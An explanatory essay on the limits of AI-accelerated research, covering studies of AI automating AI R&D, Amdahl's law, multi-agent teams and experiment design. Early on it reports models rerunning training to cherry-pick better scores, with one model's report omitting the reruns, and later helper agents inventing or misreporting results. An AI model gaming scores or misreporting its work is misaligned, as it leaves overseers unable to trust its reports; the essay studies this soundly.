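AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how long it has to wait for experiments. Its experiments run on computers, so there are no cells or patients to wait for, but training a model takes time and money. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The research group Epoch AI chose SDPO as the human method. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access, each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) to find a method that beat a strong existing one.

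On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and it achieved only 15 per cent when training times were similar. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also took advantage of random variation by repeating almost identical training runs to get a better score. Suppose a useless change leaves the average score at 50, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, so reporting only that run makes the change look worth 1.5 points. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Sol's report didn't mention its reruns.

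Epoch then tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result. A shortage of ideas therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had trouble carrying out an idea that works.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a more open task, with no score to improve. They gave the main questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent, and asked people who had written the original papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days,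 $3,000 to run the model, and separate credit for GPUs.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a rejection and a strong rejection. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But they discarded these hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

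Waiting for experiments can't explain these two failures. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. The agents' own automated reviews had raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

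Cost played a larger part in a repeat of the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. When it began a larger test of its preferred hypothesis, it had nearly 100 hours left but had already spent most of its money. A bigger budget or a better plan for spending it would have helped. Epoch's models also had limited computing time, but they used some of it to look for lucky results. So most of the failures in these two studies came from poor judgement, while the backlog in the survey comes largely from the time and cost of experiments.

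The second study covers only two papers, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. More capable models have appeared since the study and may have better judgement, but no matter how good their judgement becomes, they will still have to wait for training runs to finish.

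### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the effect of such waiting in 1967, when he was considering how much a computer could gain from extra processors. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. Nothing can speed up a share *f* of the work, such as waiting for cells to grow, but the rest can go *n* times faster. The project then takes

*f* + (1 − *f*) / *n*

and the speed-up for the whole project is the old time divided by the new one:

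*S* = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *n*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/*f*. If a fifth of the work cannot go faster, the whole project can go at most five times faster. A thousand copies that share the rest of the work perfectly would give a speed-up of 1 / (0.2 + 0.0008) = 4.98.

| Share that cannot go faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Limit |
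|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

When the fixed share is a fifth, going from 100 copies to 1,000 makes almost no difference, but halving the fixed share doubles the limit. A system that reasoned well about its research would therefore soon switch from trying to think faster to trying to shorten its experiments.

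*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post by two of the researchers who ran the study of unpublished papers, uses Amdahl's law to argue that if research has many stubborn bottlenecks, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would make it only a little faster overall. This is right if half the work can't be sped up, but if only 5 per cent can't, the same speed-up would make research almost 17 times faster. The disagreement is about the size of that share, and the evidence on it is poor. Ho and Whitfill, who ask how much a million AIs better than the best human researchers would accelerate AI progress, say that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise.

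In the economic model from Anthropic's study, AI with its current abilities roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI took over every stage that isn't physical, output would rise by a factor of up to 15 or 16. Amdahl's law gives a limit of 15 when about 7 per cent of the work can't be sped up. The researchers present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts, and fields that depend on laboratories would presumably gain less. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) warn in *Science at the Frontier* that faster work on some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. In their survey, 98 per cent of scientists still expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, but the respondents were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics.

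Amdahl's law limits how much faster one project can finish, but a whole field can increase its output by more than that if it runs more projects at once. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test. If AI makes the design instant, each drug arrives after eight years instead of ten, which is only 1.25 times faster. But if the field can now start ten times as many trials, then after the first eight years it will deliver ten times as many drugs per year. Running those trials would require ten times as many patients and laboratories.

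### Teams of copies

A thousand copies get within half a per cent of the limit only if they divide the work perfectly. Bostrom expects copies with a shared goal to avoid the quarrels of human groups, which is plausible, but they would still have to exchange what they learn. Suppose a project takes one copy 1,000 hours, including 200 hours of experiments that cannot go faster. When several copies share the other 800 hours, one coordinator has to read a report from each, which takes six minutes per report:

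| Copies | Experiments | Shared work | Reading reports | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 hours | 800 hours | None | 1,000 hours | 1 |
| 90 | 200 hours | 8.9 hours | 9 hours | 218 hours | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 200 hours | 0.8 hours | 100 hours | 301 hours | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 200 hours | 0.1 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,200 hours | 0.8 |

Ten thousand copies take longer than one, but a hierarchy would remove most of this delay. If each coordinator read ten reports and passed on one summary, a thousand copies would need three layers and about three hours of reading, and the speed-up would return to 4.9. But each summary might omit something that matters later, as an agent's notes to itself can.

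Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single language-model agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, giving each the same tools and total token budget. On financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at the same time, teams with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Teams also amplified errors, by 17.2 times when agents worked independently and 4.4 times when they had a coordinator.

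The agents in a team all had the same task, so conflicting goals don't explain these losses. The fixed token budget explains part of them, since the tokens an agent uses for messages aren't available for the task. A superintelligence with plenty of hardware could have enough tokens for both, but it would still have to take dependent steps in order, so Amdahl's limit still applies.

*CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of agents on more than 600 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and the two features could conflict. Success rates were on average 30 per cent lower than when one agent did both jobs. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, failed to do what they had promised, and were wrong about what their partners were planning. Even copies of the same model differ once they have read different files, so they may not predict each other well.

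Newer agents may be better at this. In the study of unpublished papers, each main agent gave some of its work to helpers, and five times the helpers invented or misreported results. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught the error every time. Bostrom's claim therefore looks right about motives, but having the same motive doesn't give copies the same information or let them do every step at once.

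### What limits the returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, names five factors that limit even a very intelligent system. The outside world moves at its own speed, so experiments on cells or animals take a minimum amount of time. Some questions need data that nobody has, as in particle physics. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict well. People impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and their own habits. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

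Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time, because an intelligent system can look for ways around them. It might design an experiment in a dish to replace a slower one in live animals. He estimates that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Under Amdahl's law, a single line of research can speed up tenfold only if no more than a tenth of its present timetable is fixed. Amodei's estimate therefore requires much shorter experiments, many more of them at once, or both.

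His best argument is that much of biology's progress comes from a few powerful tools, and that scientists could have found some of them sooner. They had known about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use the system to edit genes. If delays like this are common, both slow experiments and a shortage of insight have held biology back. It is hard to tell how common they are, because discoveries often look easy in hindsight.

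Sebastian Benthall reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which examines Bostrom's argument that a system might improve itself explosively. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a system can apply effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows linearly.

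Benthall looks at prediction, on which instrumental reasoning depends, and models the agent as one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose a drug cures either 60 or 50 per cent of patients, the agent considers both equally likely, and 12 of the first 20 patients recover. The agent multiplies the odds by how much better the higher rate explains this result:

(0.6 / 0.5)^12 × (0.4 / 0.5)^8 ≈ 1.5

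The odds in favour of the higher cure rate are now 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. An agent that rewrites its own program can reach this answer faster, but it can't get a more certain answer from the same starting beliefs and 20 patients. Beyond a certain point, it needs more data. If 120 out of 200 patients recover, the odds rise to about 56 to 1 and the probability to 98 per cent.

Benthall concludes that fear of a system that makes itself superintelligent is misplaced, and that policy should focus on data access and storage. His model supports the weaker conclusion that self-modification alone has limits. An agent can also act to collect more data, and it may be able to learn much more from the data it already has. The recent results in mathematics, for example, needed no new observations, only far more reasoning from axioms and earlier theorems that were available to everyone.

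### Learning from failure

Scientists need practical skills as well as facts. The blogger juggins argued in 2025 that learning new skills requires failure. A surgeon who has read every textbook will still perform a new operation badly at first, because part of the skill depends on the feel of the tissue, which no book contains. If this applies to every learner, even a superintelligence would make mistakes whenever it did something truly new.

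Information theory gives one reason to think that it does. If an agent expects an attempt to succeed with probability *p*, finding out whether it succeeded provides on average

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits of information. This comes to 1 bit when *p* is 50 per cent, 0.47 when it is 90 per cent, and 0.08 when it is 99 per cent. An agent that always succeeds as expected learns almost nothing from finding out that it did. If success and failure are all it can observe, it learns fastest from attempts that it expects to fail about half the time. Most attempts reveal more than this, since a surgeon also sees where the bleeding started, but the same principle applies to those details: an agent learns only from what it couldn't already predict.

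Defenders of near-perfect reasoning can accept this, because a failed attempt isn't necessarily a mistake in reasoning. When AIXI presses the green button to find out what reward it gives, it expects to get nothing 80 per cent of the time, yet pressing it is the right choice. A system can also learn from other people's failures or from simulated ones. People have recorded a great many failures, and KataGo learned Go from practice games against itself, where losing used only computation. The objection is strongest for a plan that nobody has tried, that no simulation represents well, and that allows only one attempt.

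### Getting more from each experiment

A better reasoner would also choose better experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. A laboratory that tests the compounds one by one may need 999 weeks. If it instead tests a mixture of half the compounds, the result rules out 500 at once. Repeating this with the remaining compounds finds the right one within ten weeks, because ten tests can distinguish between up to 2^10, or 1,024, compounds.

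It can save even more time by running all ten tests at once. The laboratory numbers the compounds from 0 to 999 and writes each number with ten binary digits. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each test then gives one digit of the right compound's number, which is 1 if the mixture kills the bacterium and 0 if it doesn't. If only the second and tenth mixtures kill it, for example, the number is 0100000001, which is compound 257.

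| Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One compound at a time | Up to 999 | 19 years |
| Every compound at once, separately | 1,000 | 1 week |
| Mixtures, one after another | 10 | 10 weeks |
| Ten mixtures at once | 10 | 1 week |

Good design has cut the wait from 19 years to a week without making the test any faster. The method relies on assumptions that may not hold in real chemistry, such as that compounds in a mixture don't interfere with each other and that tests never give a wrong result. A laboratory could guard against these errors by testing extra mixtures. But no design can produce an answer in less than a week, and if the next question depends on that answer, the laboratory will have to wait again.

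Choosing between different questions is harder than searching for one compound. A hypothesis that is easy to test may be unimportant, while one that would cost far more to test might be far more valuable. Codreanu expects AI to help scientists weigh these considerations. So far it may be having the opposite effect, since about half of the scientists in the survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

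Running many experiments in parallel requires equipment as well as good design. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built AI-run virtual laboratories, told Hall that automated physical laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Automated physical laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

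Simulation avoids the wait when scientists know the relevant laws well enough. Engineers can test thousands of circuit designs on a computer before they make a chip. Codreanu points out that researchers in computational fields can complete the whole research cycle on a computer, though they still have to pay for large simulations and find good data. A simulation of a living cell is much less reliable, because nobody knows all the rules it should follow. Researchers can instead train a model to imitate the cell, but the training data have to come from experiments and are hard to obtain for complex systems.

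Researchers can also shorten an experiment by measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. They might check within weeks whether a drug lowers blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. This helps only if the early sign predicts the later outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats were a warning of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial of two of the drugs later found that patients who took one died more often than patients who took a placebo.
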